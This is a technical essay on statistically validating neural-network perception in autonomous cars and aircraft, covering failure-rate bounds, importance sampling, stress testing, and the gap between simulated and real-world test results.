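After 1,000 tests without a failure, the tester can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate under the environment model is below about 0.3 per cent. The calculation needs no information about the network or the number of features. Corso and colleagues give a more general formula, Hoeffding's inequality, but it is much weaker here. It gives an upper limit of 4.3 per cent after the same 1,000 tests, and would need about 205,000 tests without a failure to reach 0.3 per cent.

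The tests must be new. If an engineer retrains the network on the scenes it failed and reruns the same 1,000 scenes, passing all of them may show only that the network has learned those scenes.

A limit of 0.3 per cent may also be too high. If each test represents one encounter with a blocked lane, and a car has ten such encounters a week, the limit allows about 1.5 failures a year. Lowering the limit to 0.001 per cent takes 300,000 tests without a failure, or nearly seven months at a minute per simulation.

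### Thirty-eight failures on the cart-pole

If some tests fail, the share that fails estimates the failure rate, provided the tester drew the tests at random. This condition matters in VerifAI's cart-pole experiment, where the pole-balancing network failed in 38 of 1,000 runs. Dreossi and colleagues varied the cart's starting position and rotation and the pole's mass and length.

If the tests were random, the estimated failure rate is 3.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2.8 to 5.2 per cent. Dreossi and colleagues call the parameters "randomly-sampled" in the figure's caption, but they write in the text that the reward function used to train the controller guided the sampling. If it did, the 38 failures show that the controller can fail but not how often, and 3.8 per cent is probably too high because the search favoured difficult configurations.

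### Why a clean search gives no such limit

A falsifier's tests are not independent because each depends on earlier results, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ is not the probability of a run without failures. Suppose the car fails in 5 per cent of situations, all of them with an orange car far behind the cones. The search starts with a white car close to the cones, where small changes lower the score a little, and it spends all 1,000 tests there without finding a failure. With 1,000 independent samples, the probability of missing every failure would be less than 1 in 10²².

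A search that finds no faults in this car is still some evidence that its software is sound, and it is reassuring if the same search reliably finds faults that engineers have planted in similar software. But the tester has no formula for converting that evidence into a failure rate.

### Weighting each test

Importance sampling lets a tester favour dangerous situations and still estimate the failure rate under the environment model. If the model gives test *x* the probability *P*(*x*) and the tester draws it with probability *Q*(*x*), each failure counts as *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) instead of 1. For *N* tests, the estimate is

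(1/*N*) × (sum of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) over the failed tests).

For continuous features such as distance, *P* and *Q* are probability densities. *Q* must not be zero for any possible failure, because weighting cannot correct for a test that the tester never draws.

Suppose 1 per cent of disabled cars in the environment model are orange, whatever else is in the scene, and the tester suspects that orange cars cause trouble. Half of the tests come straight from the model. The other half come from the same model, but with the car always orange. After 1,000 tests, the results might be:

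| Colour | Share in the model | Share in the tests | Weight | Tests | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 1% | 50.5% | 0.0198 | 505 | 101 | 2 |
| Any other | 99% | 49.5% | 2 | 495 | 1 | 2 |

The car failed in 10.2 per cent of the tests, but its estimated failure rate is (2 + 2)/1,000, or 0.4 per cent. The 101 failures with orange together contribute one 2, and the single failure with another colour contributes the other. That single failure also accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty in the estimate. Plain sampling would have produced only about ten orange cars, too few to measure how often they cause a failure.

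The 3/*n* rule doesn't apply to weighted tests, because each result is no longer simply 0 or 1. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a replacement. Let *Z* be a test's weight if it fails and 0 if it passes, *Z̄* the average of these values, *V* their sample variance and *W* the largest possible weight. With confidence 1 − β,

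failure rate ≤ *Z̄* + √(2*V* ln(2/β)/*N*) + 7*W* ln(2/β)/(3(*N* − 1)).

Drawing a fixed share of the tests from the environment model keeps *W* small. In the example that share is half, so no weight can exceed 2.

With only 1,000 tests, the formula gives a loose limit. At 95 per cent confidence, the limit is 2.7 per cent for the results in the table. If no test had failed, it would be 1.7 per cent, whereas plain sampling would give 0.3 per cent. With 100,000 tests and the same proportions of failures as in the table, the limit falls to 0.47 per cent, close to the estimate of 0.4 per cent.

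Dietrich and colleagues tested their method on a simulated drone with a true failure rate of about 1.37 per cent. After a million tests, the method gave an upper limit on the failure rate of 1.38 per cent, compared with 1.43 per cent for plain sampling. The gain was clearer in a braking scenario with two cars. Running ten times as many tests there brought the method's limit about ten times closer to the true rate, compared with about three times closer for plain sampling. Neither the drone nor the braking system had a perception component.

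### When the search adapts

The formula assumes that *Q* stays the same throughout, but an active sampler changes it in response to results. Dietrich and colleagues solve this by first searching for the region where failures occur, then fixing *Q* and drawing new, independent tests from it. They use only the new tests in the estimate.

A search that overlooks a whole group of failures is harder to deal with. Suppose the error in a network's distance estimate follows a normal distribution, and the car crashes if the estimate is at least 4 standard deviations too high or at least 3 too low. The true crash rate is about 1.4 in 1,000, and nearly all crashes come from estimates that are too low. A search that finds the crashes on the high side first may centre its tests there, at 4 standard deviations. Its weighted estimate of the crash rate will then be about 3 in 100,000, roughly 44 times too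 low.

The tester would see no sign of trouble, because with 1,000 tests the calculated standard error would be only about 7 per cent of the estimate. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved more generally that if the search misses a region, the estimate can be far too low while its measured error looks acceptable.

Drawing half of the tests from the environment model helps, but 1,000 tests would still have only about an even chance of including a crash on the low side. The limit from Dietrich and colleagues' formula holds either way, because its last term allows for failures the tests missed.

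Arief and colleagues train a classifier to mark out a region that contains every failure, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate instead of an estimate. However, their guarantee requires the failures to form a regular geometric pattern, and there is little reason to expect one when failures depend on the colour of a car.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure. A program trained by reinforcement learning chooses a disturbance at each step of the simulation, such as an error in the perceived position of another car. Its reward for each disturbance is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, and it receives a penalty if the run ends without a failure. The logarithms add up over the run, so among runs that fail, the most probable sequence of disturbances gets the highest total.

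Suppose the errors at five moments are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Leaving out a constant, a crash caused by one error of 5 standard deviations and four of zero has a log-likelihood of −12.5. A crash caused by five errors of 1 standard deviation has a log-likelihood of −2.5, which makes it about 22,000 times as likely. A falsifier that measures only how close the car comes to a crash would not take this difference into account.

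In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial truck's driving software this way. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the program added errors to that vehicle's perceived position. They also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative network on the most dangerous error sequences found so far and draws new ones from it.

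| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors from the noise model | 2,000 | none |
| Adaptive stress testing, after training | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling, after training | 300 | 3.1% |

By the 3/*n* rule, the random runs put an upper bound of about 0.15 per cent on the collision rate under the noise model. The 94.6 per cent is compatible with this bound because the trained program chose errors to cause collisions. Warner and colleagues do not estimate the truck's failure rate from either search.

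Adaptive stress testing also did poorly at its own goal of finding likely failures. The log-probabilities of its errors summed to −2,870 on average, compared with −1,491 for the diffusion method, so its collisions needed far less likely errors. Warner and colleagues also found that it tended to repeat a single pattern of failure. No camera or perception network ran in these simulations, so the results show how well the truck's planner handles position errors, not how often perception produces them.

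### Estimating very small probabilities

Measuring a small failure rate by random sampling takes longer than finding one failure. A tester needs about 100 failures to get a standard error of 10 per cent of the rate. If one run in 100,000 fails, that takes about ten million runs, or 19 years at one minute per run.

Multilevel splitting, one of the methods in Corso and colleagues' survey, divides a rare failure into steps that are each much more likely than the failure itself. A tester might simulate 1,000 random runs and find that the closest tenth come within 20 metres of an obstacle. The program discards the rest, copies that tenth until it has 1,000 runs again, and varies the copies at random, keeping them within 20 metres and sampling them in proportion to their probability under the environment model. Perhaps a tenth of the new runs come within 12 metres. If three more such steps lead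 to a collision, the estimated probability of a collision is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Each step needs only a few thousand simulations, depending on how many variations the program makes. But the method relies on a graded score, as falsification does, and Arief and colleagues warn that it too can miss a group of failures without any sign of it.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) estimated a failure rate for a real perception network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. A flight simulator produced the images, and the tests varied the approach angle and the distance to the runway. A test failed if the network missed the runway.

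Their program fitted a statistical model to predict where the network would fail. In each round it chose three new tests: one where the prediction was most uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one in the predicted failure region. It favored approaches that were likely in normal flight. After 999 tests, the program used the statistical model to predict the result at 250,000 grid points and weighted each point by its probability under the environment model.

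The network failed in 571 of the 999 tests, or 57.2 per cent, but the estimated failure rate was 0.58 per cent. Plain sampling would have found about six failures in the same number of tests. The estimate depends on how accurate the predictions are. The adaptive search does not bias it directly, because the weights apply to the grid and not to the tests. The estimate was within 1 per cent of the true value on three artificial problems with known answers, but the true value for the runway detector is unknown. The tests also covered the component alone, with two features, so they don't show how often a missed runway would endanger a landing.

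### The dependence on the environment model

Critics object that all these numbers depend on how accurate the environment model is. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate depends largely on the assumed probabilities of angles and distances, and recommend learning these from flight data. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, accidents became visibly more likely when the assumed probability of overlooking a hazard rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A counterexample doesn't have this weakness, because a system that crashes into an orange car has failed, however rare orange cars are.

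The best reply is that the assumptions are explicit, so a tester can check or change them. If 3 per cent of disabled cars turn out to be orange, rather than the assumed 1 per cent, the tester can use the results in the colour table to recalculate the failure rate as 0.8 per cent instead of 0.4, without running new simulations.

A tester can also choose pessimistic assumptions. Warner and colleagues treated their noise model as the largest error a safety requirement would allow, and did not measure any real sensor's errors. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet the requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one. The argument is reasonable for position errors, but their model omits other kinds of error, such as failing to detect the vehicle at all.

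In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues check the assumptions against data from the new environment. In one example, a simulated car must climb a hill while a neural network estimates its position from noisy pictures. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 1,008 cells and collected 100 estimates from each. From these they calculated a range for the probability of each error, then computed the lowest chance of success that the ranges allowed.

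From two starting points, this chance was at least 99.91 per cent, but both were near the goal, with the car already moving towards it at or near top speed. For a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect new estimates and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old ranges.

Peper and colleagues tested this check on a simpler simulation without a camera, in which an agent had to reach a point whose position it could only estimate. In four environments like the original, the check gave values from 0.65 to 0.78. In ten environments with biased estimates, where the agent reached the point in at most 50.5 per cent of runs, it gave zero every time. These changes were large. The researchers left out smaller changes because they could not tell whether the old guarantee still covered those cases. The check's value is the median over all cells, so it could miss a change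 that affects fewer than half of them, such as errors in the network's distance estimates that occur only close to the cones.

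## Whether simulated failures occur on a real track

A counterexample proves that the simulated car can fail, but the real car may behave differently. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish between false alarms, which are simulated failures that would not happen on a road, and false confidence, which arises when a simulator hides failures that would happen there.

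Fuzzing and falsification can both report failures that would not occur on a real track. Critics of falsification argue that it produces more of these false alarms, because a search for low scores finds the simulator's faults along with the car's. They say a fuzzer that draws from a sensible environment model mostly produces scenes that could occur. The most direct check is to repeat simulated tests with a real car.

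### A hesitating pedestrian

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether simulated failures occur on a real track at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. They drove around part of the site collecting hundreds of gigabytes of lidar scans, camera images and location data, and built a digital copy of that area for the LGSVL driving simulator. The real car, a Lincoln MKZ, and the simulated car both ran Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software that uses neural networks to detect obstacles in lidar scans.

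In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. A short Scenic program varied three quantities, each with a uniform distribution:

- the delay before the pedestrian starts walking (7 to 15 seconds)
- the distance the pedestrian walks before stopping (4 to 7 metres)
- the length of the stop (1 to 3 seconds)

The requirement was `always (distance > 2.5 m)`, with distance measured between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre and its side is 0.95 metres from it, so a pedestrian beside the car can violate the formula while still well over a metre away from the car.

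VerifAI simulated 1,294 tests, and 2 per cent of them violated the requirement. Fremont and colleagues plotted the results and chose seven tests for the track. Two had failed in simulation, three had passed but had settings similar to those of failed tests, and two had passed, as had the tests with similar settings. The researchers left out a group of failures with long delays because the track equipment could not reproduce them easily.

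A dummy on a motor-driven platform played the pedestrian. The platform could not start automatically after a set delay, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. Eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day for about 25 runs.

| Tests | Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | safe, but close to unsafe tests | 10 | 1 |
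| 2 | safe | 5 | 0 |

When tests that were unsafe in simulation were run on the track, 62.5 per cent of the runs were also unsafe. For tests that were safe in simulation, 93.3 per cent of the track runs were safe. In one of the unsafe runs, the car braked, repeatedly inched forward while the dummy stood still, and then hit it.

Fremont and colleagues replayed the recorded data to find the likely causes of the six unsafe runs. Perception caused only one, the collision, in which Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, Apollo predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The other four were planning failures, in which Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking.

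The percentages are uncertain, because five out of eight is compatible with a true rate of 24 to 91 per cent even if all the runs were independent, and the eight runs came from only two tests. The contrast between the two groups is better evidence. If the simulator's predictions were unrelated to the track results, a gap as large as that between 5 in 8 and 1 in 15 would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, again assuming independent runs. The simulations evidently identified a dangerous group of situations, but the study can't establish how often such predictions are right.

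Individual runs also differed widely. In one test, the smallest distance between car and pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. In another, it was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres in one track run. When Fremont and colleagues put the timings measured on the track into the simulator, the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. They concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car.

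By VerifAI's own definitions, Fremont and colleagues used model-based fuzzing with a temporal-logic monitor, although they call their method falsification. VerifAI drew the tests from the distribution in the Scenic program, and no result influenced the choice of the next test. The researchers used the robustness values only to help choose tests for the track. A study's name for its method is therefore not a reliable guide to how it chose its tests. The GoMentum results are evidence that failures found by passive sampling can occur on a track, but they don't show whether failures found by guided search can too.

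### How a search can exploit a simulator

Suppose a car really fails in 1 per cent of the scenes in an environment model, and a fault in the renderer causes false alarms in another 0.1 per cent. Random sampling will find about ten real failures for every false alarm. A guided search instead concentrates on the scenes with the lowest scores. If the renderer's fault makes the car drive through an obstacle, those scenes may score lowest, and nearly every counterexample could be a false alarm.

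The best evidence for this effect comes from a small car. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, tested three lane-keeping networks on a 1:16 scale car and in a simulator with a copy of its track. They used ordinary disturbances, such as noise, blur and bad weather, and adversarial attacks, which are changes to the image calculated to mislead the network. The table compares how severe the resulting failures were:

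| | Ordinary disturbances (285) | Adversarial attacks (36) |
|---|---|---|
| Equally severe in both | 58% | 56% |
| Worse in the simulator | 15% | 44% |
| Worse on the physical car | 27% | 0% |

The attacks made one network, Chauffeur, fail in 8 of 12 configurations in the simulator but in none on the physical car. Stocco and colleagues suggest that simulated images are easier to attack because they are clean and have predictable pixel values. With ordinary disturbances, simulator tests were more likely to underestimate the danger than to overestimate it.

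The attacks are only a partial substitute for falsification. An attack can change the image in ways that no arrangement of real objects would, while a falsifier that varies a car's position or the time of day has far less freedom to exploit the renderer. Each network also faced only 12 attacks, and DAVE-2 failed under all of them in both settings.

### Simulated sensors and real ones

A simulator can also produce false alarms without any search. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a similar small car around obstacles in four ways. The first was an ordinary simulation, and the second was a real car that received simulated sensor data. The third, mixed reality, added simulated obstacles to the real car's own camera images or lidar data. The fourth was a real car with real obstacles. These are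 the failures in the three cases where the results differed:

| System and track | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Real car and obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, difficult layout | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, difficult layout | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

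The simulator gave false alarms in the first case and false confidence in the other two. The false alarms arose partly because the camera network had been trained only on real images.

For the lidar system, the researchers traced the difference to perception. When they gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs, as the simulated car did. Better simulation of the car's steering and brakes would not have revealed these failures, because the simulated lidar data was too easy to interpret. Mixed-reality tests had the same failure rate as the real car in every case, though with only three to eight runs each.

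These results weaken the claim that plausible scenes are enough to avoid false alarms. All the layouts were plausible, because the researchers had built them on a floor. The simulated and real results differed because of the images, and a fuzzer that uses the same renderer gets the same images.

### Images with the wrong label

Fuzzers that change images directly can produce another kind of false alarm, in which the network is right and the test is wrong. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, generated images that classifiers got wrong with five tools and had 220 people label them. They called an image valid if people could recognise it as belonging to the classifier's subject, for example as any digit. They then checked whether the valid images still showed the original digit, a 5. The table gives the results for three of the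 tools:

| Tool | What it changes | Handwritten digits: valid | Of these, still a 5 | House numbers: valid | Of these, still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | pixels, very slightly | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | the input to a generative network | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| DeepJanus | curves that describe the digit's shape | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

Most of Sinvad's house numbers looked real but showed a different digit from the one intended, so the classifier's "error" was often the correct answer. DeepJanus is the closest of these tools to model-based fuzzing, because it changes a formal description of the digit and then draws the image. This approach keeps tests plausible only if the description suits the subject. DeepJanus did well on handwritten digits, for which its developers had designed the description, but on house numbers it produced black-and-white outlines that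 did not look like photos.

Automatic filters do not fully solve this problem. The two that Riccio and Tonella tried agreed with people 78 per cent of the time on average, but they rejected almost all of the house-number images that DeepJanus generated, even though people recognised 61 per cent of them.

All five tools looked for misclassified images, so these figures don't separate the effect of searching from the effect of how each tool represents an image. Both methods in the comparison by Byun and colleagues described earlier used the same generative network, so that comparison isolates the effect of searching. A smaller share of failures were valid with guided search than with the other method, which supports the critics of guided search.

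A driving simulator largely avoids the labelling problem because it supplies the correct label however strange the scene looks. Simulated scenes can still be implausible, but a Scenic program's constraints can stop a guided search from putting a car on its side, just as they do with random sampling. Much of the protection against implausible scenes that critics credit to fuzzing therefore comes from the environment model, which a falsifier can use too.

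### Tests that fail only sometimes

A simulator may also give different results when a tester repeats a test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs running in parallel as possible causes. In the GoMentum study, the simulator was deterministic, but five repeats of the same test produced different paths, because of either Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

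Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how often the same simulated test passes in some runs and fails in others. They ran each random test ten times in five combinations of simulator and driving software. For lane keeping on an empty road, about 1 per cent of tests gave mixed results. For the least stable requirement in each of the other combinations, the share ranged from 6 per cent for Pylot, which has separate perception and control, to 74 per cent for the BeamNG simulator's built-in driver.

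Most of this variation occurred in plausible simulations. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 unstable tests in CARLA and found physically impossible events in only one, where the streets disappeared. In 11 others, vehicles behaved erratically, such as suddenly turning in circles. The remaining 28 showed normal driving with small differences, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and just missed it in others. Discarding every unstable test would therefore also discard tests that reveal real dangers.

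Unstable results cause more problems for falsification than for fuzzing. If a test fails in one run out of ten, a falsifier may report it after a single unlucky run, and an engineer would need 29 repeats for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure again. The falsifier may also run many simulations near a test that scored low by chance. A fuzzer that draws independent tests and runs each one once still correctly estimates the failure rate in the simulator, because such a test counts as a failure one time in ten.

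Repeating every test is inefficient. With Pylot, Amini and colleagues found 66 tests that violated the safe distance to other vehicles when they kept the worst of ten runs, compared with 19 when they ran each test once. But the repeats took ten times as many simulations, and running that many new tests once each would have found about 190 violations at the original rate. It makes more sense to repeat only the failures and near misses.

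Another option is to run the same test in two simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a method that prioritizes tests with the same outcome in both, on the assumption that those results are more reliable. This should filter out failures caused by a fault in one simulator, but not those caused by simplifications that both share.

### A fast simulator and a detailed one

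Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, use two simulators to save time. The fast one shows the traffic in a simplified form, and the detailed one models physics and sensors more closely. SimFusion works like this:

1. Before the search, it runs a set of scenarios in both simulators and records whether the verdicts agree.
2. It trains a classifier to predict agreement from the scenario's settings, such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian.
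3. During the search, an evolutionary algorithm proposes new scenarios. SimFusion uses the fast simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and otherwise the detailed one.
4. The researchers rerun failures from the fast simulator in the detailed one and count only those that recur.

They tested two driving systems in three scenarios and compared SimFusion with three other searches. One of these used a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts a scenario's score so that the search can skip some simulations. All the searches in a scenario had the same time limit. The table gives the average number of confirmed failures over six runs:

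| Scenario | Fast simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian crosses in front of the car | 16.7 | 76.2 | 164.0 | 246.8 |
| A slower car cuts in | 0 | 128.7 | 87.7 | 177.3 |
| Lane change on a motorway | 6.2 | 16.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate method. It also used 31 per cent fewer detailed simulations during the search. For Autoware Mini, the driving system in the first two scenarios, Sorokin and colleagues report that SimFusion took an average of 62 seconds per confirmed failure, including the time to collect training data, compared with 99 for the surrogate method. In the motorway scenario, which used the other driving system, SimFusion took 8.3 minutes per failure even without counting data collection.

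When Sorokin and colleagues chose between the simulators at random, SimFusion's advantage shrank to 17 per cent for one driving system and 22 per cent for the other. Most of its improvement over the detailed simulator alone must therefore come from mixing the two simulators, not from the classifier.

The fast simulators predicted failures poorly. Their results matched those of the detailed simulators in 78.5 per cent of scenarios for one system and 62.3 per cent for the other, but most of these matches were safe scenarios. Failures occurred in both simulators in only 1.7 per cent of all scenarios. Sorokin and colleagues write that the fast simulators mainly missed failures, but their precision and recall figures imply that false alarms were more common. SimFusion also misses failures. When the researchers took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the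 detailed one, 20 per cent failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16 per cent in the motorway scenario.

"Confirmed" here means only that a failure also occurred in CARLA or BeamNG. Nobody repeated these tests on a track, so SimFusion can remove false alarms caused by the fast simulator but not those caused by the detailed one.

Disagreements between the two simulators may be the most useful result for studying perception. In the pedestrian scenario, the driving software receives the true positions of obstacles in the fast simulator but must detect them from lidar data in the detailed one. A scenario that passes in the first and fails in the second is worth checking for a perception error, though the difference in physics could also explain the failure. Dreossi and colleagues' comparison with a perfect classifier better separates perception errors from other causes.

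### Scenes rebuilt from recordings

If the images cause much of the mismatch, a tester can try to make them from real recordings. Much of the recent work uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs. A program adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the recorded images, and can then draw the scene from new camera positions, as closed-loop tests require.

*Cam2Sim* (2026) applies the technique to a research car's drive along a public street with three bends and parked vehicles. It rebuilds the road and parked vehicles in CARLA and uses Gaussian splatting to render what the camera would see. The evaluation compares the real drive with both plain CARLA images and the Gaussian splatting images, so it can separate the effect of the images from that of the road layout.

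Testers also need to be able to change a rebuilt scene if they are to use it for fuzzing or falsification. *Real2Sim* (2026) models moving objects separately from the background in recordings from the self-driving car company Waymo, so a tester can edit individual objects. To reduce the work of building many such scenes, *ReconDrive* (2026) uses a trained network to produce the blobs directly from camera images, without adjusting them separately for each scene.

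Rebuilt scenes are most trustworthy close to the recorded route. If the search steers the car far to one side or moves a parked van, the program has to fill in surfaces that the camera never saw. A falsifier could then find errors in the reconstruction, as it can in an ordinary renderer, so the tester should limit how far tests depart from the recording.

Realistic images also don't guarantee that a simulated test will have the same result as a physical one. Lambertenghi and colleagues, who reviewed 235 studies on the gap between simulation and reality, warn that including real-world content does not establish this by itself. They found that only 61 of the studies reported more than one kind of measurement, such as the similarity of sensor data together with the car's behaviour or safety. A tester who wants to rely on rebuilt scenes still has to repeat some of the tests with a real car, including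 some that passed, because repeating only the failures would not reveal tests that pass in simulation but fail in reality.

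## Using both methods on one system

A test team can sample widely to find where a system fails, work out a likely cause, and then search or sample in a much smaller region. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues did this in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). They tested TaxiNet, the experimental Boeing system mentioned earlier, which steers an aircraft along a runway and had trouble with the aircraft's own shadow.

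### Four thousand runs on a runway

TaxiNet's camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. From each image, a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and by how many degrees its heading differs from the runway's direction. A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering command.

Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. If *d* is the distance from the centreline in metres, the formula is

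always (*d* ≤ 1.5).

Many tests started the aircraft further out than that, which would violate the formula immediately. For these tests, Fremont and colleagues used a weaker one:

eventually[0,10] always (*d* ≤ 1.5).

The aircraft then has ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline, and must stay within that distance for the rest of the run. A run scores at least +0.6 if the aircraft comes within 0.9 metres after six seconds and stays that close until the end.

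A Scenic program varied six features:

- the starting point along the runway (up to 2,000 metres from one end)
- the starting distance from the centreline (up to 8 metres to either side)
- the starting heading (up to 30 degrees off)
- the time of day (6 am to 6 pm)
- the type of cloud (six options)
- the rain (none in two-thirds of tests, otherwise 25 to 100 per cent, with clouds to match)

In each 30-second run, the X-Plane flight simulator generated the images and the aircraft's motion. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used to train the network, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps in the training data. The researchers later learned the training settings, trained their own copy of the network and repeated the experiments. The published figures come from this second round.

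In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the weaker requirement only 55.2 per cent of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1 per cent of runs. This step was model-based fuzzing with a temporal-logic monitor, as in the GoMentum study, although Fremont and colleagues call it falsification. A guided search would have added little at this stage, because random sampling produced a failure about every two runs.

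### Finding out why

The researchers plotted the robustness value against each feature. TaxiNet did well in the late morning and consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also failed when the aircraft started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along the runway. The value dropped to about −30 there, meaning the aircraft ended up more than 30 metres from the centreline. The airport map showed that another runway crosses there, which interrupts the painted markings.

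The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky. Brightness alone couldn't be the reason, because the network did very well at noon. The researchers compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter.

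To test this explanation, they wrote a new Scenic program with a clear sky and a fixed starting position, and varied only the time of day, using a Halton sequence to space the times evenly. They ran the tests once with the simulator's shadows on and once with them off. The afternoon fluctuations disappeared without shadows. This is good evidence that the shadow was a cause, because nothing else differed between the two sets of runs.

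They also reran the counterexamples with the aircraft's true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the controller could handle these situations when its inputs were correct.

### The error table

Plots were enough for six features, but a tester with 14 features would have to inspect 14 plots, plus another 91 for pairs of features. VerifAI therefore stores counterexamples in an error table, with one row per counterexample and one column per feature, and includes programs that search it for patterns.

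Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues introduced the table in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018), where they tested the car detector SqueezeDet. Their program pasted pictures of one to three cars onto road backgrounds and varied 14 features, including the cars' positions and the picture's brightness and contrast. They counted an image as a counterexample if the detector's precision or recall on it fell below 75 per cent. In their short example table, one row records a Toyota in a tunnel, and two others record cars on forest roads. Each row also gives the number of the background picture, the brightness, and the car's sideways position and distance.

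VerifAI uses principal component analysis for features that have a natural order, such as brightness. The method treats each counterexample as a point, finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, and gives each feature a coefficient for how much it contributes to that direction. For 500 counterexamples, the largest coefficients were 0.74 for the first car's sideways position, 0.45 for brightness and 0.44 for contrast.

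These numbers are easy to misread, and Dreossi and colleagues interpret them in two opposite ways. They first explain that a large number marks a feature that hardly matters, since the network fails whatever the feature's value. They then conclude from the large numbers above that the network is sensitive to those three features.

The first reading is closer to what the method measures. Suppose a detector fails only when the brightness is between 0.20 and 0.25, whatever the car's position on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the failures, position varies widely and brightness hardly varies. The method therefore gives position a number near 1 and brightness a number near 0, even though brightness causes the failures. The tester can find the cause by comparing the failures with the passing tests, where brightness covers its whole range. VerifAI keeps the passing tests in a separate "safe table".

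Car models and backgrounds have no natural order, so the program counts which combinations occur most often. A forest road with a white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera appeared 13 times. Dreossi and colleagues concluded that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads. Thirteen out of 500 is weak support for that conclusion, especially without a count of how often the detector handled the same combination correctly.

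Clustering helps when a table mixes failures with different causes. If half of TaxiNet's failures started near the crossing runway in any weather and the other half occurred on clear afternoons anywhere on the runway, an average over all the rows would reveal neither cause. A clustering program groups rows with similar values, so an engineer can examine each group separately.

Real photos come without a list of semantic features, but a program can still cluster them. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues describe two tools that group similar failure images in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*. HUDD uses information from inside the failing network. SAFE treats that network as a black box and uses a second network, trained on ordinary photos, to measure how similar the images are. An engineer still has to work out what the images in a group have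 in common and test that explanation, as the TaxiNet researchers did with the shadow.

### Retraining on the failures

Counterexample-guided data augmentation adds the images that a network got wrong to its training set and records their features in the error table.

The original detector had a precision of 98.5 per cent and a recall of 98.4 per cent on ordinary test images. In the 2018 experiments, Dreossi and colleagues used four samplers to find 1,500 counterexamples each, added half of each set to the 1,500 original training images, and kept the other half for testing. They also tried the usual method of cropping, flipping and blurring existing images. The table gives the results on a test set that mixes counterexamples from all four samplers, averaged over five experiments:

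| Training images added | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| Counterexamples from random sampling | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| Counterexamples from random sampling, kept a minimum distance apart | 76.7% | 88.2% |
| Counterexamples from a Halton sequence | 79.8% | 88.3% |
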